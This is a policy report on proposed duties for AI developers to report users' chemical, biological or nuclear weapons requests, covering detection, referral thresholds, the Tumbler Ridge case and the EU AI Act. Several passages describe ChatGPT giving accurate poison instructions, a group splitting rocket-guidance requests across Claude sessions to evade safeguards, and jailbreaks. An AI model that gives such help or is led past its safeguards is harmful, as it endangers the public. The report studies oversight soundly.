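# Mandatory reporting of attempts to use AI for weapons: duties on developers and on states

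## What would be reported, by whom and to whom?

Mandatory reporting, which is still mostly a proposal, would legally require companies that develop AI models to tell a government when a user seeks a model's help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. Governments would also have to pass on what they learn to other governments.

The companies include OpenAI, which runs the chatbot ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Both monitor for misuse and have found it. Hundreds of users reportedly asked ChatGPT about making poisons or biological weapons from summer 2025 on, according to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*. The companies largely decide for themselves what to tell the authorities. In the United States, no broad legal requirement makes developers disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused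 concrete harm, as Merken and Scarcella (2026) explain in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*. They were writing about model behaviour rather than user requests, but the gap is much the same for both, because obligations tend to begin once someone has been harmed.

### The path of a report

A report begins inside the developer. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how automated tools flag an account or a conversation. These tools include blocklists and classifiers, which are models that sort text into categories such as harmful and harmless. A trained reviewer then reads the flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation and the account's behaviour over time. The reviewer may dismiss the case, find a breach of the rules that leads to a ban, or escalate it. Staff investigate a small share of cases more deeply, rating the risk on structured criteria.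 OpenAI makes a referral, which is a report about a particular user, to the police when conversations point to "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

OpenAI wrote those criteria with shootings and bombings in mind, and left them flexible because a user may never mention the target, means and timing in a chat. The word "imminent" still fits a person with a gun better than one who spends a year collecting laboratory equipment.

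Most cases never reach the police, because OpenAI settles most bans directly with the user. Sometimes this looks like a mistake afterwards. Christian recounts in *OpenAI Flagged a Mass Shooter’s Troubling Conversations With ChatGPT Before the Incident* that OpenAI's systems flagged the future attacker before the mass shooting at Tumbler Ridge in British Columbia. Employees urged a referral, but the company's leaders decided against it. Outsiders can't easily know how often this happens. OpenAI made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, but Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that it gave no baseline. Without a count of the serious cases that reviewers considered, it is unclear whether the referrals were nearly all of them or a small fraction.

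Anthropic likewise decides for itself whether to report misuse. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers seven areas of misuse, including biological misuse, and says that the company shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate". A mandatory duty would replace that discretion with a rule.

The rule would also have to say who receives the reports. Police can investigate a person, while a regulator has no detectives but can ask the company why its safeguards let something through. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) notes that California's law on frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models) sends reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services, with a faster route to "an appropriate authority" when somebody's life is at risk. Alternatively, a single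 office could receive all reports and forward each to the agency in charge. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center does this for events as different as railroad accidents and suspicious activity at sea. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite it as a way to save people who report incidents from having to work out whom to call.

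The authority may then act on the report, and may also tell other states. The International Atomic Energy Agency already runs systems through which countries report incidents at nuclear facilities to one another, and it generally expects a country to have national reporting in place before joining the main one. National reporting would also have to come first for AI, because a government cannot pass on attempts that nobody has reported to it. Resolution 1540, which the UN Security Council adopted in 2004, obliges all states to keep CBRN weapons and related materials from non-state actors such as terrorist groups. It does not bind companies, so a developer has a duty to report only if a state's own law creates one.

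### Attempts, incidents, near misses and capability findings

An attempt is a user's effort to get help with a weapon from an AI model, even if the model doesn't help or no harm follows. For example, someone who asks a chatbot how to make a nerve agent and is refused has made an attempt.

"Incident" is a much less settled word. Sidhu and colleagues compared the definitions in laws and public databases and found that some require actual harm while others require only the possibility of harm. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, requires actual harm. Its definition, which *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) builds on, covers events in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. A poisoning that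 a chatbot's instructions helped to bring about would therefore be an incident. If the same events could plausibly have led to a poisoning but had not yet done so, the OECD would call them a "hazard". The AI Incident Database, a public collection to which anyone can submit cases, counts "near harm" as an incident too. Statutes add their own qualifiers and lists of what counts. The EU AI Act defines a "serious incident", and California law defines a "critical safety incident". The meaning of "incident" therefore depends on whose definition is in use, and the safest reading is "an event that this particular law or scheme makes reportable".

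A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Wei and Heim add that the harm is generally avoided because of circumstances beyond the system's control. Suppose a model gives a user workable instructions for a poison, but the plan fails because a chemical supplier turns down the order. That is a near miss, because the supplier's decision was outside the model's control. If the model refuses the request instead, its safeguard has worked as designed. On that reading, most refused requests are not near misses, and a scheme that collected every near miss could still leave them out.

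A dangerous-capability finding is a result, usually from testing, that a model could help somebody make a weapon, whether or not anyone has tried to use it that way. For example, OpenAI internally rated its GPT-5 model as high-risk in summer 2025 because it could help people with limited education create biological hazards, according to The Decoder's account of reporting by the Wall Street Journal. The company lowered the rating that autumn. Wei and Heim would also call such a finding a "hazard", but they use the word for a condition in a system, while the OECD uses it for an event.

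Findings about a model's capabilities affect how worrying an attempt to misuse it is. Anthropic tested two models from 2025, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found them well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, so it gave them lighter safeguards than it would give a more capable model. A skilled user who made a dangerous request to one of those models was asking for help it could not provide. The same request from the same person would be more worrying if made to a stronger model.

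### Sharing, reporting and responding

People who discuss these duties often treat three activities as one, and the Frontier Model Forum tried to distinguish them in May 2026. The Forum is an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes information sharing as a continuing exchange, in several directions, among developers, researchers and governments for learning and prevention. For example, a developer shares information when it notices a new way of disguising questions about toxins and warns its competitors.

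Incident reporting is a company's formal notice to an authority after an event that meets set criteria, usually because the law requires it. The information flows one way and gives the authority some oversight. Incident response means containing an event and recovering from it in real time, and is done mostly by the developer's own staff, sometimes with government agencies. The Forum warns that a duty to report does not by itself create the ability to respond. An agency notified of a planned attack on a Sunday cannot act on the report if nobody reads its inbox that day.

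The Forum wants companies to share near misses and other early signs mainly on a voluntary basis. It argues that if the legal triggers are too broad, the volume of reports will hide the serious ones, and companies will become wary of volunteering anything that might count against them. The Forum's members are the companies that a broad duty would bind, which is a reason to read its argument with some caution. But Wei and Heim, who reviewed reporting in nine safety-critical industries from aviation to pesticides, also caution that low thresholds can flood a system with reports of doubtful use.

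The idea that voluntary sharing could replace a duty to report seems weaker for weapons. As of May 2026, the Forum had piloted its sharing agreement only among its members and was still exploring how to include governments. The agreement covers flaws in models, threats directed at models, and dangerous capabilities. It would cover a jailbreak (a way of phrasing requests that gets round a model's safeguards) used by a would-be poisoner, but it doesn't obviously cover the poisoner's name or the materials they wanted to buy.

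Referrals do not fit neatly into the Forum's scheme either. Like an incident report, a referral goes one way, from company to authority, but at present it is usually voluntary, and it is about a person. Wei and Heim observe that reporting systems generally pursue either safety learning or accountability, and that few manage both. In their account, the party that learns, or is held accountable for the harm, is usually the one that made or ran the product, whereas police who receive a referral want to stop the user. "Reporting attempts" could therefore mean telling a regulator that attempts of a certain kind are under way, which need not identify anybody, or referring a user to the police, which is of little use unless the user is identified.

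### Harm or suspicion as the trigger

The effect of a duty to report attempts depends heavily on what triggers it. A harm-triggered duty begins only when injury, death, damage or another listed harm has occurred. A suspicion-triggered duty begins earlier, when a company has stated grounds to suspect a crime or a threat. In many countries, banks have a suspicion-triggered duty to report money laundering.

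Reporting duties in AI law have so far mostly depended on harm having occurred. Sidhu and colleagues classify the definitions of both the OECD and the EU AI Act as depending on realised harm. California's list includes one event that can precede injury, a model deceiving its own developer, but that does not cover a user's request for a weapon. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found no instrument that imposes a binding duty to report near misses. China is a partial exception. As Wei and Heim describe, a regulation of August 2023 requires providers of generative AI to report "illegal content" to the government. The content itself triggers the duty, so neither an injury nor a theory about the user's plans is necessary.

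An attempt that hurts nobody is not reportable under a harm-triggered duty, however alarming it was, but it may be under a suspicion-triggered duty if the evidence meets the stated grounds. Other fields offer a rough idea of how many events only a suspicion-triggered duty could cover. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. Another estimate is that there are up to 300 times as many near misses as harmful events. These ratios should not be applied to weapons attempts, because those are deliberate and hospital errors are accidents. But harm is probably rare among the attempts that developers detect.

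Harm is a matter of fact, but the developer may not know that its model played a part. Wei and Heim treat noticing an incident and tracing it to an AI system as separate problems. In one of their examples, the explosion of a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas, it was the authorities who announced that the driver had used ChatGPT in planning the blast. Evidence for a suspicion is already in the developer's own records, but it is hard to interpret because people also ask about violence and poisons for historical, educational and fictional reasons. A reviewer who dismisses a real threat may allow another Tumbler Ridge, but one who reports too readily may send the police to a harmless chemistry student.

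### Three test cases

Three invented cases show where the two kinds of duty part ways.

In case A, a user asks a model for help making a toxin. The model refuses, and nothing else in the account suggests that the user means harm. This is an attempt, but the user might be a novelist, a bored teenager or somebody at the start of a plan. A harm-triggered duty does not apply. A suspicion-triggered duty might, depending on its wording. "Any request for help with a weapon" would cover case A, but "reasonable grounds to suspect a planned attack" probably would not.

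In case B, the model gives useful help, and later messages suggest that the user is buying materials. Nobody has been harmed, so a duty triggered by harm still does not apply, although a report could do the most good at this point. The term "near miss" does not quite fit either, because it describes an event that is over, and case B is still going on. A similar case has already occurred with conventional weapons. Anthropic found a group in northern Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles, splitting the work across sessions so that no single one revealed the purpose. The safeguards blocked many of the requests but not all, and the group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success. Anthropic voluntarily banned the accounts and passed threat information to public- and private-sector partners.

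In case C, an attack injures people, and a model helped the attacker prepare it. A harm-triggered duty can apply if the law lists injuries of that kind, the model's role in them meets the law's test of causation, and the developer learns of the connection. By then the police will have their own investigation. The developer's report may still help them find accomplices, and it may show a regulator which safeguard failed, but it comes too late to prevent the injuries.

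## How do developers find weapons requests, and when do they tell the police now?

In each of those cases, the developer first has to notice the request among a vast number of harmless ones. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, according to a letter from OpenAI's vice president for global policy to the Canadian government (O'Leary, 2026). No staff could read everything they write, so software screens it first and people see only what the software flags.

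### From a flagged message to a closed account

A classifier scores how closely a message resembles known examples of a forbidden request, and flags the message if the score passes a threshold the developer sets. Lowering the threshold catches more people who mean harm, but also more who don't, such as toxicology students.

Besides classifiers and blocklists, OpenAI uses reasoning models, which work through a text in steps before classifying it, and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files. Hash-matching suits images of child abuse because the same files keep circulating. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic (2026) made 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such material, 12,614 of them from matched files. Hash-matching is of little use for weapons requests because the wording is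 new each time. The software has to assess what each request means, and will probably be wrong more often.

Developers also have to look beyond single messages. Questions about laboratory equipment or the opening hours of a public building are ordinary on their own, but they look more worrying if one account sends both in the same week as a furious message about the people who work in that building. OpenAI tries to catch such patterns within long conversations and across separate ones. This is harder than scoring one message, and it requires the company to keep and connect a user's past chats.

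Once software has flagged an account, a person reviews it. OpenAI limits what its reviewers can see and has them work inside secure systems. They can see the user's words and behaviour on the service, but these may not reveal a real name or an occupation. In harder cases, investigators can search outside the company's records. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how investigators compared what one user had told ChatGPT with public material online and found activity that fitted the user's description. In another case, they closed a network of accounts behind a fake dating agency. Neither case involved weapons, but the same kind of search might show that a person asking about toxins works in a hospital or has been posting threats.

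A serious breach usually leads to suspension. OpenAI may also close the user's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones, and the user can appeal. Anthropic closed 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026 for breaches of every kind, including use of Claude from unsupported regions. It received about 398,000 appeals and reversed its decision in about 42,000, or a little over a tenth. It's hard to estimate an overall error rate from these figures because fewer than 4% of the banned users appealed, and those who did were probably more likely than the rest to be innocent.

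The main reason for developers to be slower to refer users to the police than to ban them is that a company can reopen a wrongly banned account but can't undo a mistaken referral once officers have visited someone. That person may never find out who referred them. However, a ban leaves the user with whatever intention they had before, and they can open another account, try a competitor's chatbot or download a model altered so that it no longer refuses.

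### What the companies' policies commit them to

OpenAI has worded its test for referring a user to the police in several ways. Gizmodo wrote in 2025 that a human reviewer could report a user who posed an imminent threat to others. *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (Geist, 2026) quotes the standard OpenAI cited after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". By April 2026, the published version no longer included the words "serious physical", though OpenAI may not have meant much by the deletion.

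To call a risk "credible", a reviewer has to believe that the user means it and could perhaps carry it out. With a gun, this depends mostly on the user's state of mind, since guns are easy to use. With a biological weapon, it also depends on the user's skill, which few reviewers could judge without a specialist. "Imminent" refers to timing, so a slow plan can be entirely credible without being imminent.

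Anthropic's standard for consumers is in its privacy policy, which it revised effective 8 July 2026. ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms, shows the old and new wording side by side. Before the change, Anthropic could disclose personal data if it determined that disclosure was necessary to protect somebody's health and safety, among other grounds. It may now do so on a "good-faith belief" that disclosure is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm to a person or to property, or to address illegal activity. The harm doesn't have to be imminent, so the wording allows Anthropic to refer a user earlier than OpenAI's test would suggest. But the clause doesn't require a referral, so Anthropic could decline to refer a user who met every condition without breaching its policy.

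The new wording also leaves out many users. According to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, the July changes apply to the consumer plans (Free, Pro and Max), while separate agreements cover business customers and the platform developers use to build their own products. People who use Claude through someone else's app may therefore be subject to different terms.

Anthropic is stricter when the authorities ask for data first. It will not hand over user data at a government's request without valid legal process, such as a subpoena or a warrant, unless it believes there is an emergency that may lead to imminent physical harm or death. Such requests are of limited help with attempts because the police have to know about a suspect before they can ask. If they learn of an attempt early, it will usually be because a developer told them. Requests are also fairly rare. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*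 counts 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026. In the previous half-year, OpenAI received ten and disclosed data in response to one. The company made the more than 200 referrals that Rijo reported for the third quarter of 2026 on its own initiative.

Google's clearest published commitment is about dangerous models. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, found in a November 2025 comparison of company policies that Google DeepMind aims to share information with governments if one of its models reaches a capability level that poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". Anthropic had promised to notify the US government if a model needed stronger protections than its second safety level. Both commitments concern what section 1 called capability findings, and neither obliges the company to report a user. On reporting users, ConductAtlas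 records that Google's notice for YouTube Kids, a different product from its Gemini chatbot, relies on a "good-faith belief" much as Anthropic's clause does. Meta may share information where reasonably necessary to prevent a death or deal with illegal activity.

The Future of Life Institute found no published framework for reporting serious incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. But the 2023 regulation described in section 1 requires Chinese developers to report misuse by users as well as illegal content. One of them, Z.ai, told the Institute that it had set up a 24-hour protocol and government contacts for particular risks, such as biological ones. The regulation mainly controls information, so it may be a poor guide to how a duty aimed at weapons would work.

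For companies elsewhere, Emily Laidlaw, who holds a research chair in cybersecurity law at the University of Calgary, told the Canadian radio station 620 CKRM that each AI company sets its own policy on when to inform the police. The same message could therefore lead to a report to the police at one company and only a ban at another.

### The weapons questions put to ChatGPT

On 25 July 2026 the Wall Street Journal published an investigation into weapons requests to ChatGPT. According to Pearl's summary, *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (2026), the Journal's sources were current and former employees of the major AI companies, including OpenAI, along with policy advisers and researchers who study biological weapons. They said that hundreds of users around the world had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons. OpenAI said that most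 of the questions were about poisons. Pearl dates the questions to the summer of 2025, while The Decoder reports that they have continued since then.

Some of the users received the information they asked for. According to people familiar with the matter, specialists in biology and terrorism later reviewed the exchanges and judged some of the answers "deadly accurate". Employees thought a high-school biology student could have followed them. OpenAI suspended the accounts but did not tell any authority, and the law did not require it to.

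OpenAI said it refers such queries to law enforcement when it considers them credible, real-world dangers, so it presumably judged that these were not. It also told the Journal that it designs its models to refuse harmful requests, evaluates them before release, and can identify and disrupt attempts to get harmful biological information. But it had a commercial and scientific reason to limit refusals. Executives reportedly told staff that the models shouldn't say "no" too often because that would hinder health researchers. This may help explain why the model answered, but not why OpenAI told nobody afterwards. If anything, a company that lets its model answer more freely has more reason to check closely who is asking.

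The reporting does not establish how many of the hundreds of users intended to poison anyone. Pearl takes it to imply strongly that they were ordinary people using ChatGPT rather than company testers, but notes that the Journal does not fully explain how the detections came about. Ordinary users can also test a chatbot, for a dare or an article. CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) suggests that some similar requests to other companies' chatbots may have been stress tests. Neither Pearl nor CybersecAsia mentions anyone who went on to obtain materials or hurt someone, or says how many of the hundreds received the detailed answers.

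OpenAI may have been wrong to keep quiet, because it judged credibility mainly from text. Police can check whether a person has made threats before, has a record of violence or has recently bought something alarming. A request that looks idle to OpenAI may look serious to police who have a complaint from the user's former wife. That is a good argument for passing on at least the worst of these exchanges, such as those in which a user got a working answer and gave no innocent reason for wanting it.

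As of July 2026, Pearl suspects that reliable books are probably more dangerous than chatbots for now. That judgement is about how much help a chatbot gives, whereas a referral to the police is about the user. Somebody who wants to poison a relative is just as dangerous if the chatbot only repeated what was in library books, and their question may be the only sign of the plan that anyone else sees.

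### Tumbler Ridge and the change in OpenAI's test

A shooting put OpenAI's referral test under pressure. On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, including children and an educator, and then died by suicide, according to eWEEK's *OpenAI Discovers Mass Shooter's Secret ChatGPT Account* (2026). *Closing the Reporting Gap* (Van Dort, 2026) reports that twenty-seven people were injured.

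OpenAI had banned the attacker in June 2025, about eight months before the attack. Its automated system had flagged messages describing scenarios of gun violence, and about a dozen employees then reviewed them. CIPPIC, a public-interest law clinic at the University of Ottawa, says some of those employees saw a potential for real violence and wanted to alert the Canadian police. The company's policy required signs of "credible and imminent planning", and it decided the messages did not meet that standard. So the system detected the threat, and the failure came when the company applied its own threshold.

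OpenAI defended the decision at first. It warned that "over-enforcement", meaning too many referrals, could distress young people and invade their privacy (MobileSyrup, 2026). This concern has some merit, since teenagers write violent fiction and say dreadful things they don't mean. The decision may even have been correct under the rule at the time, because an attack eight months away is not imminent in any usual sense. If so, the rule was badly suited to people who think about violence for a long time before they act.

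The ban did not stop the attacker from opening a second account, which OpenAI's system for spotting returning users missed. The company found that account only after the police had named the attacker publicly, and then shared it with them.

Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI's representatives and threatened to legislate. Two days later, on 26 February, O'Leary sent her letter. She wrote that OpenAI had worked with experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement to refine its criteria, and had made the criteria more flexible, as section 1 described. She added that under the new criteria OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025 to the police if it discovered that account today. She also promised a direct point of contact for the Canadian police, better detection of people who return after a ban, and periodic checks of the automated systems' thresholds.

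O'Leary said the work with the experts took place "several months ago", so OpenAI could have made some of the changes before the shooting. Global News asked OpenAI exactly when it made them and got no answer. The date matters because a company that relaxes its threshold could review the accounts it closed under the old one. If OpenAI had relaxed its threshold by December 2025, it might have found this account before the shooting by reviewing that year's most worrying bans. O'Leary did not promise such a review in the letter.

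Her statement about the June account also raises a question about what OpenAI means by "imminent". The evidence in the account has not changed, and the attack was still eight months away. If that now counts as an imminent risk, OpenAI must be using the word quite loosely, perhaps to mean that the person could act at any time. That reading would suit weapons attempts much better than the ordinary one, but O'Leary did not discuss chemical or biological weapons, so it is unclear whether OpenAI applies it to them. Users asked ChatGPT the poison questions at about the same time as the future attacker sent his messages, and OpenAI probably judged both by the older criteria. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI would refer any of the users who asked about poisons to the police today.

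British Columbia's premier, David Eby, said that from the outside it "looks like" OpenAI could have prevented the killings. That is possible, but after a referral the police would still have had to take the messages seriously, find grounds to intervene and monitor the person for eight months.

In December 2026, US prosecutors asked AI companies to adopt a lower threshold for referring users than OpenAI's. ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026) describes letters signed by 21 members of Prosecutors Against Gun Violence and sent to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, DeepSeek and several other companies. The group wanted people to review high-risk conversations about firearms, and companies to refer serious threats to the police or mental health crisis teams. It complained that OpenAI had no mandatory policy of alerting law enforcement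 to users who indicate a plan to harm others.

The prosecutors also wanted chatbots to withhold information that could help someone commit gun violence, and companies to publish their firearm policies in one place and audit them. They called for a "crisis protocol" that starts when a user shows both an interest in firearms and violent or suicidal intent, and stays on even if the user then claims to be role-playing. Requiring both signs is sensible, and the same test could apply to weapons requests, where an interest in toxins is common and becomes alarming mainly when the user also wants to hurt somebody. The group asked the companies for meetings, but its letters have no legal force, and each company can still decide what counts as a serious threat.

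### How many referrals would be right?

Any of these tests will catch innocent people, because very few chatbot users are planning an attack. A worked example with assumed numbers, none of them from a company, shows the extent of the problem.

Suppose that a chatbot has 500 million users, 100 of whom intend to make or use a weapon. A classifier that catches 95% of those 100 and wrongly flags 0.01% of everyone else would produce 95 true flags and about 50,000 false ones, so only about one flagged user in 530 would be a real danger. A company that referred every flag would overwhelm the police, which is roughly what Laidlaw meant when she called reporting every suspicion "just not workable".

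If human reviewers then keep 90% of the true flags and 1% of the false ones, about 86 true cases and 500 false ones are left. If the company refers all of them, roughly one referral in seven involves a true case.

Multiplying odds gives the same result and makes it easier to see what drives it. At the start there is one dangerous user for every 5 million others. The classifier is 9,500 times as likely to flag a dangerous user as a harmless one (95% divided by 0.01%), and the reviewers are 90 times as likely to keep one (90% divided by 1%). Multiplying 1/5,000,000 by 9,500 and then by 90 gives about 0.17, or 17 right referrals for every 100 wrong ones. Together the two filters improve the odds 855,000-fold, but most referrals are still wrong.

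The table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| What changes | True referrals | False referrals | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86 | 500 | 15% (1 in 7) |
| 10 users have real intent | 9 | 500 | 1.7% (1 in 59) |
| 1,000 users have real intent | 855 | 500 | 63% |
| Classifier wrongly flags 0.1% | 86 | 5,000 | 1.7% (1 in 59) |
| Classifier wrongly flags 0.001% | 86 | 50 | 63% |
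| Classifier catches only 50% of real cases | 45 | 500 | 8% (1 in 12) |
| Reviewers keep 10% of false flags | 86 | 5,000 | 1.7% (1 in 59) |
| Reviewers keep 0.1% of false flags | 86 | 50 | 63% |
| Reviewers keep only 50% of true flags | 48 | 500 | 9% (1 in 12) |
| 1 billion users, still 100 with real intent | 86 | 1,000 | 8% (1 in 13) |

The share of correct referrals depends mostly on how rare dangerous users are and how often each filter wrongly flags harmless ones. Raising the classifier's catch rate to 100% would only increase the share from 14.6% to 15.3%. The catch rate still matters because dangerous users who are missed go unreported. In the original example, 14 or 15 of the 100 dangerous users are missed, five by the classifier and the rest at human review.

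In practice a developer can't adjust these numbers separately. Suppose it raises the classifier's threshold, so that false flags fall to 0.001% but only 60% of the real cases are caught. After review, the police receive 54 true referrals and 50 false ones, which looks far better to them. But 46 of the 100 dangerous users now go unreported, about three times as many as before.

The reviewers' 1% may also be too optimistic. The false flags that reach them are the innocent requests that look most like guilty ones, such as a novelist's questions about a fictional poisoning, and a careful attacker will pose as a novelist. The workload, at least, seems manageable. If each flag took ten minutes, about four people could review all 50,000 in a year, although some cases would take far longer.

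It is hard to know which row of the table best fits CBRN weapons. Fewer people plan chemical or biological attacks than shootings, so the number with real intent may be nearer to 10 than to 100, in which case nearly every referral would be wrong. But innocent people often talk about violence and seldom ask for complete instructions for making a poison, so a classifier for weapons might raise fewer false flags than one for violence in general. The harm from a false referral depends on what the police do with it. If an officer checks a name against existing records and closes the file, the innocent user loses some privacy and may never know. An armed search of the user's home would do much more harm.

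The same arithmetic applies when a company relaxes its test, as OpenAI did. If a strict test, which demands clear signs of planning, keeps half of the true flags and 0.1% of the false ones, it yields about 48 true referrals and 50 false ones. A looser test, with the original rates of 90% and 1%, yields 86 true referrals and 500 false ones. The company finds 38 more dangerous people and refers 450 more innocent ones, or about twelve for each additional dangerous person found. For a weapon that could kill hundreds, that may well be justified if the police begin with a quiet check. Nobody outside OpenAI can work out the real ratio, because the company has not published how many of its referrals were correct.

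## Does the EU AI Act require developers to report attempts?

Without a law, OpenAI and its competitors can strike that balance wherever they like. When Wei and Heim reviewed the field in July 2025, only the EU and China had adopted incident reporting mandates for general-purpose AI. The duties in the EU AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, are triggered by harm, so a developer almost certainly does not have to report an attempt that has hurt nobody. It may have to tell the EU's regulator that its safeguards have stopped working, and some attempts could come to light that way.

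### Two duties for two kinds of company

Article 73 of the Act applies to providers of high-risk AI systems. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, a provider is anyone who develops or commissions such a system and puts it on the market under their own name. High-risk systems are those that EU legislators thought could significantly harm health, safety or fundamental rights, such as software that controls a medical device or ranks job applicants.

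The provider reports to the market surveillance authority, a national product regulator, in the country where the incident occurred. Under Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* (2024), it must report as soon as it establishes a causal link, or the reasonable likelihood of one, between its system and the incident, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. *EU Commission Seeks Feedback on Draft Guidance for AI Incident Reporting* (Werner, 2025) describes shorter limits of ten days and two days for the most serious cases.

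A general chatbot is not usually a high-risk system, because that classification depends mainly on what a system is for. Article 73 would therefore seldom apply when somebody asks ChatGPT about nerve agents.

Article 55(1)(c) covers the large chatbots because it applies to providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers must track, document and report "relevant information about serious incidents", along with possible corrective measures. The reports go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models, and to national authorities where appropriate. Companies must report "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, but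 the article sets no number of days.

Both duties can apply to the same event. If a software company builds a high-risk diagnostic tool on OpenAI's model and the tool injures a patient, the software company would report under Article 73, and OpenAI might have to report under Article 55.

Article 73 has probably had little practical effect so far. Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* gives its starting date as 2 August 2026. Six days before that, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force. This amendment postponed the obligations for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards companies were supposed to follow were late. The proposal for the amendment would have moved the deadline to December 2027 for systems considered high-risk because of their use, and to August 2028 for those in regulated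 products, according to the newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce*. The amendment did not defer the duties on general-purpose models, as the law firm Steptoe points out. Those duties have applied since August 2025.

The Commission has also been slow to explain Article 73. It published draft guidance and a reporting template in September 2025 and took comments until 7 November (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). In February 2026 the AI Office still listed guidance on serious incidents among the documents due that year. Developers of chatbots can use the draft only by analogy, because it does not cover Article 55 (European Commission, 2025).

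### What makes an incident "serious"

Both articles depend on the definition in Article 3(49). A serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" at least one of four harms:

- (a) The death of a person or serious harm to a person's health. Most successful poisonings would fall here.
- (b) A serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The disruption has to be both, so a chemical scare that closes a railway station for an afternoon would not count.
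- (c) An infringement of obligations under EU law that are intended to protect fundamental rights. A recruitment tool that discriminates against women is a typical example.
- (d) Serious harm to property or the environment, such as a toxin that kills a farmer's herd.

Only limb (c) can apply without physical damage, and it fits weapons attempts poorly. Someone who plans a poisoning threatens other people's right to life, but limb (c) covers breaches of particular duties under EU law, and the planner would normally be breaking national criminal law.

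The word "indirectly" covers harm that occurs through another person's decision. If a system misreads a scan and a doctor then gives the wrong treatment, the system has indirectly led to the patient's injury. It is less clear whether this applies to a chatbot whose instructions a poisoner follows, because the poisoner acted on purpose, whereas the doctor was misled. The definition covers incidents as well as malfunctions, so it probably wouldn't help a developer to argue that a model that did what its user wanted has not malfunctioned. Recital 115 of the Act also refers to serious incidents caused by the "development or use" of a model, which seems wide enough to include use by a criminal.

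It is much less clear how large the model's contribution has to be. A chatbot that only repeated an encyclopaedia's warning about a toxic substance may have made no difference. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* raises the problem of how authorities could apply the threshold for a "serious" incident uniformly, and DLA Piper's *European Commission seeks feedback on draft guidance on serious AI incidents* (2025) notes that many of the terms are vague or undefined.

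The phrase "leads to" is clearer. The Commission's original 2021 proposal for the Act also covered incidents that "might have led or might lead" to a listed harm. The legislators dropped those words, so it is hard to read the definition as covering near misses or unfinished plots.

### What the Code of Practice adds

Article 55 does not specify in detail what a company should put in a report. The AI Office's voluntary *Code of Practice* (2025) provides that detail, and Commitment 9 of its safety and security chapter covers serious incidents.

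Companies that sign the Code take on duties that apply before anyone is hurt. They undertake to look for signs of serious incidents in police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. They also make it easier for users, and for businesses that build on their models, to report problems. The Code suggests further methods, including collecting information about breaches of a model's use restrictions and the incidents that result. One of its recitals explains that by the time a company hears of a serious incident, the records of what led up to it may be scattered or overwritten. A developer that deleted its logs of weapons requests every week could find after an attack that the relevant records were gone.

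Deadlines depend on the harm, and mostly match those in Article 73.

| Harm | Article 73 (high-risk systems) | Code of Practice (general-purpose models) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model | No separate limit | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days | 15 days |

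The outer time limit for reporting under Article 73 runs from when the provider learns of the incident, whereas the limit under the Code runs from when the company learns that its model was involved. In a poisoning, the second date could be months after the first, since the police may take that long to search the suspect's laptop.

A company that has signed the Code must also report if it only suspects, "with reasonable likelihood", that its model contributed to a harm that has already occurred. Suspecting that a user is planning to cause harm doesn't trigger any of the reporting deadlines.

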